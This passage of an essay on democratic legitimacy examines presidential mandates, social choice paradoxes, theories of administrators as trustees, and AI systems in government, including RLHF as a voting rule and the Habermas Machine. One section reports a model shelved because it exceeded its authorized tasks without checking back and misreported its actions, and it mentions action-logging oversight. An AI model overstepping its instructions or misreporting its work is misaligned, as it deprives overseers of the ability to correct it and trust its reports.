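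How often such extreme cases occur is an empirical question, but even if they are rare, the mandate defence needs evidence of what voters think about particular policies, which a count of votes for candidates doesn't provide. In November 2024, Missouri voters gave Trump about 58% of their votes and, on the same day, approved a state constitutional right to abortion that leading Republicans in the state opposed. This disagreement concerned only one issue, so it isn't an example of Ostrogorski's paradox, but nobody could have discovered it from the presidential count.

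### Dahl and the election of 2024

In "Myth of the Presidential Mandate" (1990), the political scientist Robert Dahl credited Andrew Jackson with the idea that a president has a special claim to speak for the people, and Woodrow Wilson with developing it more fully. Winning an election gives a president the legal powers of the office. The claim that voters also endorsed his policies is about what they thought, and Dahl argued that nobody had good evidence for claims of this kind before systematic opinion surveys began around 1940. Evidence since then has often weighed against such claims. Many people called Ronald Reagan's 1980 victory a mandate for his policies, for example, but surveys suggested that much of his support came from dissatisfaction with Jimmy Carter.

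Dahl's objection is easier to answer than Riker's, because a president could meet it with good surveys, which would not help against a cycle.

In 2024 Trump received 49.8% of the popular vote and Kamala Harris 48.3%. He fell short of a majority, and because roughly a third of eligible citizens did not vote, fewer than one in three eligible citizens chose him. Still, more voters quite likely preferred him to Harris than the reverse, since he would have needed the support of only about one in nine of those who voted for other candidates to have a majority against her alone.

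The election result is decent evidence of whom a majority wanted as president, but much weaker evidence of what policies they wanted. Schedule Policy/Career is one of the better cases for the administration, because Trump had promised during the campaign to restore his 2020 order on removing officials, and voters who looked into it could have known what he would do. Still, someone who wanted lower prices and disliked the plan for the civil service may well have voted for him, and someone who liked the plan may have voted against him over abortion. Finding out whether a majority wanted this policy would require asking people about it separately.

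If 70% of voters had supported Trump, there would be less room for majorities against him on every issue, but a majority could easily oppose him on this one. A promise can bind a president even if he has no mandate. He may owe it to the people who relied on his word to keep it, whether or not they were a majority.

### Control by dismissal

Most of the scholarly case for presidential control survives this criticism because it doesn't depend on mandates. Steven Calabresi argued in 1995 that the president and vice president are the only officials a national electorate chooses. Members of Congress have reasons to favour their own districts, and a powerful committee chair may answer to a single district while shaping policy for everybody. A president who wants to be re-elected has to care about a much larger public. This argument is about incentives, so it holds even if voters don't agree on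 any policy.

Elena Kagan made a related argument in "Presidential Administration" (2001), after working in the Clinton White House. She wrote that when a president openly directs agencies, citizens can more easily see who is responsible for what the agencies do, and that a president with a national constituency is likely to consider the general public's preferences. But an argument for letting presidents direct officials need not be an argument for forbidding Congress to limit that power. Kagan accepted that the Constitution allows Congress to make some agencies independent, so her dissent in *Slaughter* 25 years later, as a justice, is consistent with the article.

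The second defence relies on the threat of removal, which is less useful than it sounds because a president can ignore the majority on every issue and remain in office. Suppose the five voters in the table are judging an incumbent, where X means "did well" and Y means "did badly". On each of taxes, health care and energy, a majority thinks she did badly, but three of the five still re-elect her. This does not refute the defence, which doesn't claim that voters who keep a president approve of her policies. Dowding's modest standard, that bad presidents should lose more often than good ones, may still be met, since the theorems don't rule it out.

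The Constitution also bars anyone from being elected president more than twice, and Trump had already won twice when OPM issued the rule, so voters cannot dismiss him at another presidential election. They can punish his party, which he may care about, and Congress can impeach him, though removing him requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Kupor's remark about the election cycle therefore describes a first-term president better than it describes Trump. The electoral system also weakens Calabresi's claim about a national constituency, because presidents win by states. A candidate has good reason to attend to a few closely contested states, and in 2000 and 2016 the winner received fewer votes nationally than the loser.

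In "The Consent of the Governed" (1997), Cynthia Farina objected to resting the legitimacy of regulation on one election. She argued that citizens consent to government through many institutions over time, and that the president cannot stand in for all of them. Her argument seems especially persuasive for small decisions. Hardly anyone will change their vote for president over how much risk a drug may carry, so a president has little to fear from deciding it badly. Kagan could reply that every alternative has the same problem, since voters are even less likely to punish a member of Congress for the decision and cannot punish an independent commissioner at all.

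Lisa Bressman objects in "Beyond Accountability" (2003) that, to be legitimate, agencies need to avoid arbitrary decisions as well as answer to a majority. An official who grants a permit to a steelworks and refuses an identical one to its competitor has acted badly even if the president told her to and the voters like the president. Bressman wanted agencies to state the standards they were applying. A defender of presidential control can accept this, since a president could dismiss officials at will while courts still required agencies to give reasons. Her objection is therefore more a limit on the second defence than an alternative to it.

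Riker also relied on inherited constitutional limits, and he would probably have agreed that the voters' power to remove a president is no reason to free the president from other restraints.

### Two elected principals

The removal defence also does not show that officials should obey the president rather than Congress. Voters can dismiss members of Congress too, and Congress gave FTC commissioners their protection from dismissal.

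The example of the five voters shows how a president and a legislature can conflict even when both are representative. Suppose the voters elect X's candidate as president and then choose a legislature that follows the majority on each issue. The legislature enacts Y's policies on taxes, health care and energy. An official now serves a president who campaigned on X's policies, under statutes that require Y's. The president and the legislature can each point to a three-to-two majority of the same voters, whose views have not changed, so the rule that an official should carry out the people's will gives her no way to choose between them.

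American law gives her part of an answer. A valid statute generally overrides a presidential order that conflicts with it, and the president has a duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed. MeriTalk quotes Kupor as referring to "lawful orders", which suggests that he accepts this. But it can be hard to know which statutes are valid and what they mean. However willing to obey, an FTC official needed a court to settle whether Slaughter was a commissioner. A compliant official would have treated her as dismissed in March 2025, let her back in when a judge ordered it, and shut her out again when the Supreme Court suspended that order.

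Dismissal at will favors the president over Congress, the other principal, even when the law is clear. Suppose an official believes that an order violates a statute. If she refuses, the president's appointees can dismiss her within days and she cannot appeal, although OPM requires agencies to adopt internal policies against retaliation. If she complies, Congress's remedies are slower. It can hold hearings or withhold money. The Congressional Research Service points out that it could also take back the power it gave the president over civil service jobs, or define the disputed terms more narrowly. But the president can veto such a bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers. An official who wants to keep her job therefore has a reason to interpret unclear statutes as the president does.

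The majority in *Slaughter* argued that agencies free of the president often become more subservient to Congress rather than independent. That may be true, and it usefully corrects the idea that an independent agency answers only to its own expertise. But it is incomplete as an argument from democracy, because Congress is also elected. The Court considers Congress's influence improper because the Constitution gives Congress the power to make laws and the president the power to execute them. A person can accept that division without believing that either Congress or the president speaks for the people.

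### The official who refuses

The president's lack of a mandate does not entitle an official to substitute her judgement for his. If the people have no collective preference about energy policy, she cannot be carrying one out when she delays the president's policy. Voters did not choose her and cannot dismiss her, so she lacks both the mandate the president claims and the accountability he at least partly has.

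An official might appeal to public opinion on the particular issue. In the five-voter example, an official who refuses to carry out X's energy policy can truthfully say that three of the five voters prefer Y's. But if officials in all three departments did the same, the government would end up with YYY, which three of the five like less than the programme they voted for. Each official would be following the majority on one issue, but together they would defeat the majority that voted for X's programme, and none of them has been authorised to decide which majority counts.

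The comments on OPM's rule are an even weaker basis for resistance. Of the 40,500 comments OPM received, 94% opposed the rule and 5% supported it. The commenters chose to write, many had a direct interest, and some wrote on behalf of organisations with thousands of members, so the comments are not a representative sample of the public. They may contain excellent reasons for abandoning the rule, but an official who cited the 94% as the people's verdict would be using worse data than the administration to make the same kind of mistake.

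An official who refuses an unlawful order relies on the statute, which also binds the president, and needs no theory about what the people want. She may also have reasons of conscience to resign or to tell Congress what is happening. The usual arguments for job protection don't depend on a mandate either. Congress wanted to discourage corruption and to keep experienced people when administrations changed. People can disagree about whether those benefits justify the risk that a protected official will sometimes obstruct an elected president, but neither side has to assume that the official judges the popular will better than the president does.

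## A proposal to treat administrators as trustees

When the law leaves an official a choice, she has to decide what to do even if she cannot claim to know the people's will better than the president does. If there is no popular will to carry out, she needs something else to be faithful to. Jackson thinks it should be the interests of the people her agency serves. Other writers propose the procedure that produced the statute, a principle she can state in public, or the voters' latest choice of government.

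### What a trustee represents

Unlike an agent, who follows her principal's instructions, a trustee acts for a third party. In Jackson's example, a parent appoints a trustee to invest money for a child. If the parent tells the trustee to put the money into the parent's pyramid scheme, the trustee should refuse, because her duty is to the child. In government, Congress authorises an agency by statute, and the beneficiary is the public or some part of it, such as consumers or people who face discrimination. Congress decides what the agency may do but does not direct its daily work.

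A trustee can act for beneficiaries who have no will or do not exist yet, such as children and future generations. Jackson extends this to people whom poverty has effectively shut out of politics, and to ordinary citizens when a question is too complex for them to form a view. A trustee can also act for people whose preferences form a majority cycle, so someone persuaded by Riker can accept the model.

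The model lets unelected officials decide what is good for other adults, so it is less obvious why it is democratic. Jackson's test is what the political theorists Nadia Urbinati and Mark Warren call democratic autonomy, roughly that the ruled take priority over their rulers and have an equal part in their own government. Elections are one way to achieve this. Another is to let citizens object, because a decision-maker who expects objections may choose differently.

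On this account, citizens authorise an agency indirectly, by electing the legislators who create it. The authorisation carries less weight if gerrymandering or corruption distorted the legislature. Citizens can contest what the agency does by commenting on its proposals or supporting a presidential candidate who promises a different policy. An administrator, as trustee, has to listen to objections and answer them, but does not have to give way.

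Jackson sets three minimum duties. A trustee must not serve herself, as the Social Security Administration would if it spent pensioners' money on lavish offices. She must not do anything that nobody could believe is good for the beneficiary. And she must believe, after proper investigation, that her decision serves the beneficiary. Jackson wants courts to enforce these duties lightly, much as Delaware judges rarely overrule company directors unless they were reckless or self-serving. Beyond these minimum duties, Jackson considers the public interest a political question.

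She thinks American agencies largely meet this standard already. The Administrative Procedure Act requires them to invite comments on most proposed rules and to explain their decisions, and courts can strike down arbitrary ones. Agencies hire most staff on merit. But two of the protections Jackson relied on have since weakened. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* a few months after her article appeared, and *Slaughter* sharply limited Congress's power to shield agencies from the president. Both decisions make it riskier for officials to act on her argument about what they owe the public, but neither refutes it.

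### When a trustee should resist

Jackson gives four examples of resistance that she considers democratic:

- The EPA faces presidential appointees who want to erase its pollution policy and congressional hearings meant to embarrass it. It should stand firm until lawmakers pass a new statute.
- The Department of Education cancels student loans under an emergency statute, knowing that a rich industry lobby blocks any legislation on the subject.
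- One party controls Congress and the presidency and tries to rewrite the election rules in its own favour. A civil rights agency steps in to protect the right to vote.
- The Attorney General refuses a president's order to use the Justice Department to overturn an election.

The Attorney General hardly needs the trustee model, because the order is unlawful. The EPA can also cite a statute, at least if its opponents want it to stop enforcing the law altogether. But if they only want a different permissible reading, as Reagan's appointees did with the bubble, career officials who prefer the old reading cannot rely on the statute.

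The student loan example depends much more on the model and is the most troubling. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a large loan cancellation plan, holding that Congress had not authorised it. Jackson argues that a corrupt legislative process may excuse an agency from waiting for clear authority. But an official with different politics could decide that environmental lobbyists had silenced mining towns, and use an emergency statute to suspend pollution limits. If this official and one who cancels loans are both honest and have done their research, Jackson's minimum duties give no basis for distinguishing between them.

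The main danger of the model is that a trustee may mistake her own values for the beneficiary's interests, and voters cannot remove her as they can remove a legislator. Jackson replies that the vagueness of "best interests" is "a feature, not a bug", because it keeps the question open to political argument. But argument is a strong check only if someone can overrule a trustee who loses the argument. A president who can dismiss her has that power, but then she is independent only as long as he tolerates it. Congress can overrule her by statute, but only with the consent of several veto players.

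The problem from social choice theory also arises for the trustee model. Suppose an agency is trustee for three towns, and ranking three flood-defence plans by how well they serve each town's interests produces Condorcet's three rankings. Each plan is then worse than some other plan for two of the three towns. The agency can rule out plans that would be bad for everyone, but it has to choose among the rest itself. Jackson can accept this, since she never claims that a trustee discovers the one correct answer.

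### Obeying a fair procedure

Proceduralists would rather the official did not make that choice. They hold that a statute binds because it came from a fair procedure that treated citizens as equals, whether or not it expresses anything those citizens collectively want. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron defends a well-known version of this view in *Law and Disagreement* (1999). He argues that people disagree about justice but need common laws, and that giving each person's vote equal weight respects them all, including those who lose. An official who sets a statute aside because she thinks she knows better gives her own opinion more weight than anyone else's. Executing the statute strictly therefore respects other citizens, even if there is no popular will.

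A theorem that Kenneth May published in 1952 supports the claim that majority rule is fair. With two options, it is the only rule that meets four conditions:

1. It gives a result, possibly a tie, for every set of votes.
2. It treats all voters alike.
3. It treats both options alike.
4. If an option is tied or ahead and somebody's vote moves in its favour, that option wins.

The proof is short. Because the rule treats voters alike, only the number of votes on each side matters. If the numbers are equal, the result must be a tie, since swapping the options' names would leave the numbers unchanged. Now suppose A has more votes than B. If enough of A's supporters abstained to make the numbers equal, the result would be a tie. If they then returned one at a time, the first would break the tie in A's favour, by the fourth condition, and A would stay ahead as the others returned.

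May's theorem does not cover the choice of which two options to vote on. When a chair leads Condorcet's three voters to plan C, each vote meets all four conditions, but the chair has still chosen the result. A proceduralist can reply that the agenda must be fair too. The group could, for example, draw the order of voting by lot, which would give each plan a one-in-three chance of winning if people vote sincerely. The result would then bind the voters as a coin toss binds two people who agreed to it.

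Legislatures do not usually draw lots, but their members often choose the people who control the agenda and can replace them, which partly answers the objection. This answer is weaker when members do not know that someone has designed the agenda for a purpose, as in the flying club. A strict proceduralist would have to say that a decision made this way is less binding, and an official can seldom tell which statutes were passed this way.

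### Giving consistent reasons

Patty and Penn, in *Social Choice and Legitimacy* (2014), start from the theorems instead of trying to avoid them. They point out that Arrow's problem can arise from combining any criteria, including those a single court or agency must weigh. Their opening example is gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral districts to disadvantage a party. In two Supreme Court cases from 1986 and 2004, justices and litigants proposed six tests of a fair map. The tests conflict, because a map with compact districts may be less neutral between the parties. In 2004 four justices concluded that courts could not decide such claims. Patty and Penn instead think that when no choice is clearly best, the government owes citizens a justification for the one it makes.

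In the chapter *A Social Choice Theory of Legitimacy*, Patty and Penn (2014) define a principle as a relation p that compares policies in pairs, where x p y means that x is better than y according to the principle. The only requirement is asymmetry, so x p y and y p x cannot both hold. A principle can therefore leave some pairs unranked, and it can form a cycle. A decision sequence is the series of steps that leads to the final choice. In *The Possible Dream*, a review of the book, Nou explains that legitimacy in their theory requires each step to be consistent with the principle, later steps to follow from earlier ones, and the rationale to explain why some alternatives were left out.

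The flood-defence plans show roughly how this can rule out a choice even when there is a cycle. Suppose the principle is majority preference. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, while D, which is plan A with the expensive contractor, beats only B. A government that chooses A can say that A is better than B and D, and that it left out C because B is better than C. It could defend B or C in a similar way. A government that chooses D can say only that D is better than B, and must then explain why it left out A, which beats both B and D. It could answer that C beats A, but C also beats D. So the principle allows three of the four plans and rejects the one that wastes money.

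Patty and Penn prove that at least one choice always meets their condition, but they do not say which principle a government should use. In *Principles and Legitimate Choice* (2014), they take the principle as given and treat it as the accepted standard for comparing the options. This leaves a large gap in an account of legitimacy, because people who disagree about policy very often disagree about the standard.

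Nou finds the theory most persuasive for agencies. American courts judge an agency's decision by the reasons it gave at the time, not by better ones its lawyers think of later. The courts also ask for a rational connection between the facts and the choice, which is called hard look review. Nou thinks hard look review may be the best example of the theory, and she criticises the book for omitting it.

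Under this proposal, officials might choose first and find reasons afterwards. In the flood-defence example, an official who wants A, B or C for private reasons can give an impeccable explanation for it, so the explanation is no evidence of why she chose it. Patty and Penn are open about this. They require the choice to be consistent with the goal, and they write about how imperfect decisions can be "rationalized and defended".

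Reasons given in public are still useful if other people can check them. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Department's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence suggested it was contrived. The judges could see this only because they had records of how the department made the decision. A requirement to give reasons therefore works much better when officials also have to disclose how they reached the decision.

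### Letting agencies respond to voters

Jerry Mashaw, an administrative law scholar, defended delegation on different grounds in "Prodelegation" (1985). Critics had argued that Congress should write detailed statutes so that voters could hold legislators responsible for policy. Mashaw doubted that more detail would give voters much more control, because they choose legislators on their general positions and can't vote separately on each clause. He also argued that broad statutes let policy change when voters elect a new president, even if Congress doesn't amend the law.

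Suppose a statute sets the limit for a pollutant at 50 units, and most voters later want 40. If the president and one chamber of Congress agree with them but the other chamber prefers 55, the limit stays at 50. Under a broad statute, the president's appointees could lower it to 40, but the next president's appointees could raise it to 70 even if most voters still wanted 40. Delegation makes policy more responsive to presidential elections, but Ostrogorski's paradox shows that a president can win even when most voters disagree with him on each issue.

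David Spence and Frank Cross rely less on the president in "A Public Choice Case for the Administrative State" (2000). They argue that rational voters may want agencies to make many decisions, because agencies have the time and expertise to find out which policy would produce the results voters care about. The argument is plausible for technical questions, since a voter who wants safe drugs probably does not want her representative to write the testing protocol. It is less persuasive when voters want different results, because expertise cannot settle that disagreement.

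David Schoenbrod raised a more practical objection in *Power Without Responsibility* (1993). He argued that delegation lets legislators take credit for popular goals and blame the agency for the costs of reaching them. For example, they can promise clean air and then complain about the permits the agency requires. If voters can't tell whom to blame, neither the legislators nor the president has much reason to fear them. Mashaw's argument is therefore strongest where the president openly takes responsibility for what the agency does.

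### A cut to a heating allowance

Suppose a statute lets an agency pay "households in need" up to $1,000 each every winter, and 100,000 households receive the full amount. A minister with lawful power over the agency's budget tells it to save $10 million next winter. The official in charge could read "in need" to cover every household below an income limit, and pay each of them $900. Or she could read it to cover only households that would otherwise go cold, in which case 90,000 would still get $1,000 and the other 10,000 would get nothing.

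A trustee would find out what losing $100 would do to the poorest households and what losing $1,000 would do to the rest. After hearing from recipients, she would choose the reading she honestly believed was better for them. She might also refuse to make the cut, since Jackson writes that a trustee should reject instructions that do not serve the beneficiary, and cutting a heating allowance seldom helps the people who receive it. The answer changes if the official thinks her beneficiary is the whole public, including taxpayers.

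A proceduralist would say that the cut binds the official if the minister's power came from a fair procedure. That procedure has not settled who should bear the cut, so the official should ask the minister rather than decide for herself. If the minister doesn't answer before winter, she could keep the agency's existing reading and pay everyone $900. This probably relies least on her own judgement, though she would still be making a choice.

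Patty and Penn's condition allows either reading, as long as the official can justify it by the accepted principle. If the principle is to protect the households most at risk from cold, she can adopt the narrow reading, but she would also have to explain why she did not pay $950 to the 90,000 and $450 to the 10,000, which saves the same amount. If the principle is to treat all current recipients alike, she should pay everyone $900. If nobody has settled the principle, the theory does not supply one.

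On Mashaw's view, the official should look to the government that voters most recently elected. If it campaigned on protecting the poorest, she has a reason to choose the narrow reading. Under Spence and Cross's argument, she would look more to what voters would want if they knew what the agency knows. The two approaches can conflict, because a minister might prefer to take $100 from everyone just to avoid news stories about families who lost the whole allowance.

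Suppose the minister orders the narrow reading. The proceduralist obeys, and so does an official who follows Mashaw. Patty and Penn's condition also requires somebody to publish a justification that fits the accepted principle. The trustee obeys only if she believes the order serves the beneficiaries, so she alone of the four might put her own judgement of their interests above a lawful order.

If the official then discovers that 3,000 of the 10,000 excluded households would go cold, the narrow reading covers them too. At $1,000 each, the agency would save only $7 million. To save the full $10 million, it would have to pay all 93,000 households about $968 each, which the minister has not ordered. On any of the four views, the official should tell the minister before sending the payments.

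## AI systems as perfectly compliant executors

Given the same order to cut the heating allowance, a perfectly compliant machine would pay exactly what the order specified, even if the saving fell short. It would report the shortfall only if the minister had also told it to report problems.

Some governments now want AI systems to do a large share of officials' work, so the compliant executor is no longer purely hypothetical. Such a system could be designed to obey whoever holds office, or to work out what citizens collectively want from what they tell it and act on that.

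### An AI that obeys the office-holder

The American plans of 2025 came mostly from people around the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting team early in President Trump's second term. Haskins and Elliott's *A DOGE Recruiter Is Staffing a Project to Deploy AI Agents* reports that Anthony Jancso, one of DOGE's first recruiters, advertised for people to deploy AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, in federal agencies. He claimed to have found more than 300 roles with almost fully standardized procedures and said that agents could free at least 70,000 full-time workers for other tasks within a year, though some former colleagues replied to his post with clown emojis.

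Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans*, worried that executives could alter the government's behaviour at once if AI systems did the work of civil servants. A new president's orders often have little effect until civil servants change what they do, and the number of civil servants slows that change. Replacing tens of thousands of officials is a huge undertaking, but a single change to a prompt, the written instructions an AI system follows, could make a welfare programme favour one group over another. By comparison, Schedule Policy/Career required a new regulation and an executive order, and the administration would still have to replace anyone it dismissed.

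Schneier and Sanders concede that the same speed could let new leaders carry out the wishes of the people who elected them. That depends on whether those people want the leaders' policies. With the five voters in Ostrogorski's paradox, obedient AI could switch taxes, health care and energy to party X's policies in an afternoon, although three of the five would object to each change.

The warning also applies to Congress. Statutes leave room for judgement, which is now shared among thousands of people, many of whom stay in their jobs through several presidencies. If AI agents carried out statutes under the president's command, the president could exercise nearly all of that judgement himself, and Schneier and Sanders think he would find it easier to subvert what Congress intended.

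### What governments have automated

The American plans had mostly failed by 2026. Schneier on Security's *DOGE’s Flops Shouldn’t Spell Doom for AI in Government* found few successful examples of automation, though DOGE had planned to use an AI tool to eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules. DOGE later quietly dissolved. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that more than 387,000 federal employees had left through dismissals, layoffs or buyouts since Trump's inauguration, while the government had hired roughly 123,000. There is little sign that machines took over the work of those who left.

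The White House budget office publishes an inventory of how agencies use AI. Its April 2026 edition lists 3,611 uses, of which agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Agencies classed 445 uses as high-impact, meaning the AI's output is the principal basis for an outcome. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that for more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation, agencies had left out some of the required information about managing risk. The inventory also omits whatever DOGE deployed. It is therefore too incomplete to establish exactly how much influence the systems have, and it does not show that they have replaced civil servants.

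In April 2026 the government of the United Arab Emirates set a target of moving half of its sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years, for "autonomous execution and decision-making" (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*). In May the cabinet approved a list of the first services to move and a programme to train 80,000 employees (Dubai Media Office, *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*).

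The systems in operation by late October were more modest. *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026), from the state news agency WAM, describes a platform in Abu Dhabi that automatically renews certain licences and medical appointments, and an assistant in Ajman that renews trade licences. Dubai's electricity and water authority says it has converted 16 of its 21 services. Other projects are still to come. The cabinet approved a national strategy and a shared technical platform in November, and a general assistant for the public is due in March 2027, according to The National's *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (2026).

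Most of these services apply an existing rule. A trader who has paid the fee and has a valid tenancy contract will get a licence, and only the wait can vary. The government has also announced assistants for tax auditing, which could involve more judgement. But Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services* reports that the minister for AI said about 30% of services are too risky for the government to consider automating.

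The Emirates are hereditary monarchies, and their citizens do not elect the rulers who set these targets. An agent that obeys these rulers perfectly is efficient in the same way as one that obeys an elected president. The agent's obedience therefore cannot be what makes the president's instructions democratic.

### Obedience is an assumption

Real AI systems do not reliably do as they are told. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back for instructions, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done.

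Inaccurate disclosure may be the worse fault in a public administration. If an agent exceeds its instructions, the minister can correct it and voters can blame her for deploying it, but only if the agent discloses what it did. The United Arab Emirates plans to connect every federal AI agent to a "control tower" that logs its actions for continuous auditing by people and other AI systems. This is a sensible precaution, but a government would have little need for it if it could assume that its agents would obey.

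A government that buys its AI also depends on the seller. *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government 'for the People'?* (Goodwin and Salem, 2026) discusses a dispute between the Defense Department and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI system Claude. Anthropic refused to let the department use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, which would have barred defence contractors from doing business with it, though the administration later softened its position. The refusal came from a private company, not an official, so a government that automates its civil service to escape unelected vetoes may still face one from its supplier.

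Even a system that accepts every order has to interpret the vague ones. If a statute promises help to "households in need" and the minister does not define the phrase, the AI must ask her or use the reading its training made most natural. It may apply that reading to all 100,000 households at once. This would at least treat like cases alike, which a hundred officials with their own opinions might not do. But the company that trained the system would have influenced public policy without being asked to.

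### An AI that works out what citizens want

The second design would replace the minister's instructions with the citizens' own. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, describe how to judge such a system. They treat it as a social choice function, a rule that takes everyone's stated preferences and selects an outcome:

f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y

Here X is a request, Pᵢ is what stakeholder i has said she wants, and Y is the system's output. A stakeholder may have written only a sentence or two, so another model may have to predict which of two outputs she would prefer. The table gives the main axioms, which are properties a good system should have.

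| Axiom | What it requires | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | It makes no difference who stated which preference. | A system that ignores everyone satisfies it. |
| Participation | Nobody gets an output she likes less because she stated her preferences. | It does not guarantee her any influence. |
| Unanimity | If everyone prefers Y₁ to Y₂ and Y₁ is possible, the system does not choose Y₂. | It settles nothing when people disagree. |
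| Majority criterion | The same, but with a majority in place of everyone. | If majorities cycle, no output satisfies it. |
| Pareto efficiency | If someone prefers Y₁ to Y₂, nobody prefers Y₂ and Y₁ is possible, the system does not choose Y₂. | An output that is ideal for one person and terrible for the rest can satisfy it. |

Bachmann and colleagues do not expect any system to satisfy these axioms perfectly. They propose testing a system on many inputs and counting how often it violates each one. For the last three axioms, a tester can also compare the system's output with what it would have produced if it had ignored the stakeholders. If every stakeholder prefers the output that ignored them, something has gone wrong with the consultation.

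These are useful tests, but Condorcet's three voters show the limits of the majority criterion. Each plan loses to another, so if all three are possible, an AI system would count as violating the criterion whatever it did. Better technology would not help, because the system would already know the voters' preferences exactly.

The formula also takes the list of stakeholders as given. In one of the paper's examples, a chatbot that helps secondary school students choose a university course has ten stakeholders: the educational authorities, the parents' associations and eight educational institutions that each want a prominent place in the answers. The students are not on the list, and if all ten stakeholders count equally, the institutions have a large majority. Bachmann and colleagues acknowledge that they have not settled who should count or how much weight each group should have. They want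 people to decide such questions democratically too, perhaps through a council advised by experts, but somebody would first have to choose the council.

The system could also try to be fair over time. If Condorcet's voters chose a plan every year, it could give each of them her favourite one year in three. This resembles the proportionality that Bachmann and colleagues discuss, under which a group with 20% of the stakeholders should be able to influence at least 20% of the decisions. Taking turns is an attractive way to deal with a cycle, but it shares out power rather than finding something the voters collectively want.

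A less ambitious system might identify only which options society can accept and leave the final choice to somebody else. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem and shows that different rules protect different people. Suppose 100 citizens consider five plans, and 70 approve of plan E while the other 30 disapprove of it and rank it last. E passes if the rule requires only majority approval.

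But Dong and colleagues also define a rule that protects minorities. A group that makes up a share s of the citizens can block an option if no member approves of it and the share of options that every member prefers to it is greater than 1 − s. The 30 prefer 80% of the plans to E, which is more than 70%, so they can block it. A group of 15 with the same preferences could not, because it would need more than 85%. But if someone added five plans that those 15 also preferred to E, they would prefer 90% of the list to E and could block it. Whoever draws up the list can therefore decide whether this minority has a veto.

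### What training from human feedback adds up

Many AI systems already combine people's preferences, though not as part of any plan for government. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, paid annotators compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. A reward model learns to give each answer x a score r(x) that fits these choices, and the developer then trains the AI system to produce answers with high scores. The usual formula for the probability that an annotator prefers x to y is

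1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y)))

so equal scores mean an even chance, and a bigger lead means a more likely win.

This procedure is in effect a voting rule. Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that when annotators have different preferences and the model does not account for the differences, it ranks answers by the Borda count. This is because the best fit makes each answer's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. If annotators compare every pair equally often, an answer's total wins are its Borda points, and an answer with more wins must have a higher score.

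In Mackie's example of 100 voters, B wins the Borda count although a majority puts A first. If those voters were annotators, the reward model would learn that B is best. A would have won by 51 to 49 if the developer had asked them only about A and B. The developer can change which of two answers the system favours by asking about a third.

Because of Arrow's theorem, a cleverer formula will not remove every such problem. Abhilash Mishra argued in 2023 that no single voting rule can align an AI system with everybody's values through a democratic process, and that developers should have to disclose the rule they use. Luise Ge and colleagues found in 2024 that common ways of fitting the reward model can produce one that ranks an answer above another even when every annotator prefers the second. This can happen when the score must be a weighted sum of an answer's features, because there may be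 no set of weights that reproduces all the annotators' judgements. Ge and colleagues also designed rules that avoid this failure.

The Borda count and majority voting usually produce the same result in national elections, but they may do so less often when choosing among an AI system's possible answers, since there are far more of these than there are parties. Even if annotators agreed about everything, their agreement would show what the people the company hired wanted, not what an electorate wanted.

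### The Habermas Machine

The best-known attempt to find a collective view with AI is the Habermas Machine, a system that collects views directly from citizens. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, published a study of it in 2024. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that legitimate decisions come from free and reasoned discussion among equals.

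The system worked with small groups of British participants on questions such as whether to lower the voting age.

1. Each participant wrote down her opinion.
2. A language model drafted a set of statements that might express the group's common ground.
3. A second model predicted how each participant would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule called the Schulze method combined the predicted rankings and selected a winner.
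5. Participants criticised the winning statement, and the system used their criticisms to write and select a revised one.

In all, 5,734 people took part. When they compared the machine's statements with ones written by a participant acting as mediator, they preferred the machine's 56% of the time and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Agreement within the groups rose by about eight percentage points after the discussion. A virtual citizens' assembly of about 200 people chosen to resemble the British population produced similar results.

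The system can write statements that people with different opinions are willing to endorse, which is an achievement. But its margin of 56% to 44% is fairly modest, and it was compared with ordinary participants, not professional mediators.

The machine can deal with cycles by using the Schulze method, which selects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise compares the strength of the chains of majorities leading from each option to the others. With Condorcet's three voters, all the majorities are the same size, so the method produces a tie that something other than the voters' preferences must break.

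The system's influence over the options matters more in practice. The researchers wrote the question, and the language model wrote every draft that the voting rule considered. Participants could object to the winning statement but could not put a different one to the vote. Searching for statements everyone will accept can also favor vague ones. In the imaginary legislature that had to define a source of pollution, the bill that left the term undefined beat every alternative, and officials still had to choose a definition. Participants' clarity ratings suggest that the model mostly avoided vagueness, but endorsing a clear statement about the voting age is still much easier than writing an election law.

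Melanie Garson, a specialist in conflict resolution at University College London, pointed out that a minority may be too small to influence the Habermas Machine's statement even if the result affects that group the most. She also noted that participants could not explain their feelings to one another and develop empathy. The machine's designers acknowledged that it could not check facts or keep a discussion on topic. In 2025 Manon Revel and Théophile Pénigaud argued that systems of this kind can help people explore what they might agree on, but warned against using them to make binding decisions or to justify decisions already made.

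Someone has to choose whom to ask, which options to offer and which rule to use to combine the answers. If a minister makes those choices, she can get her way while appearing to defer to the public, and a compliant AI system will have replaced the official who might have objected.

### Officials as veto players

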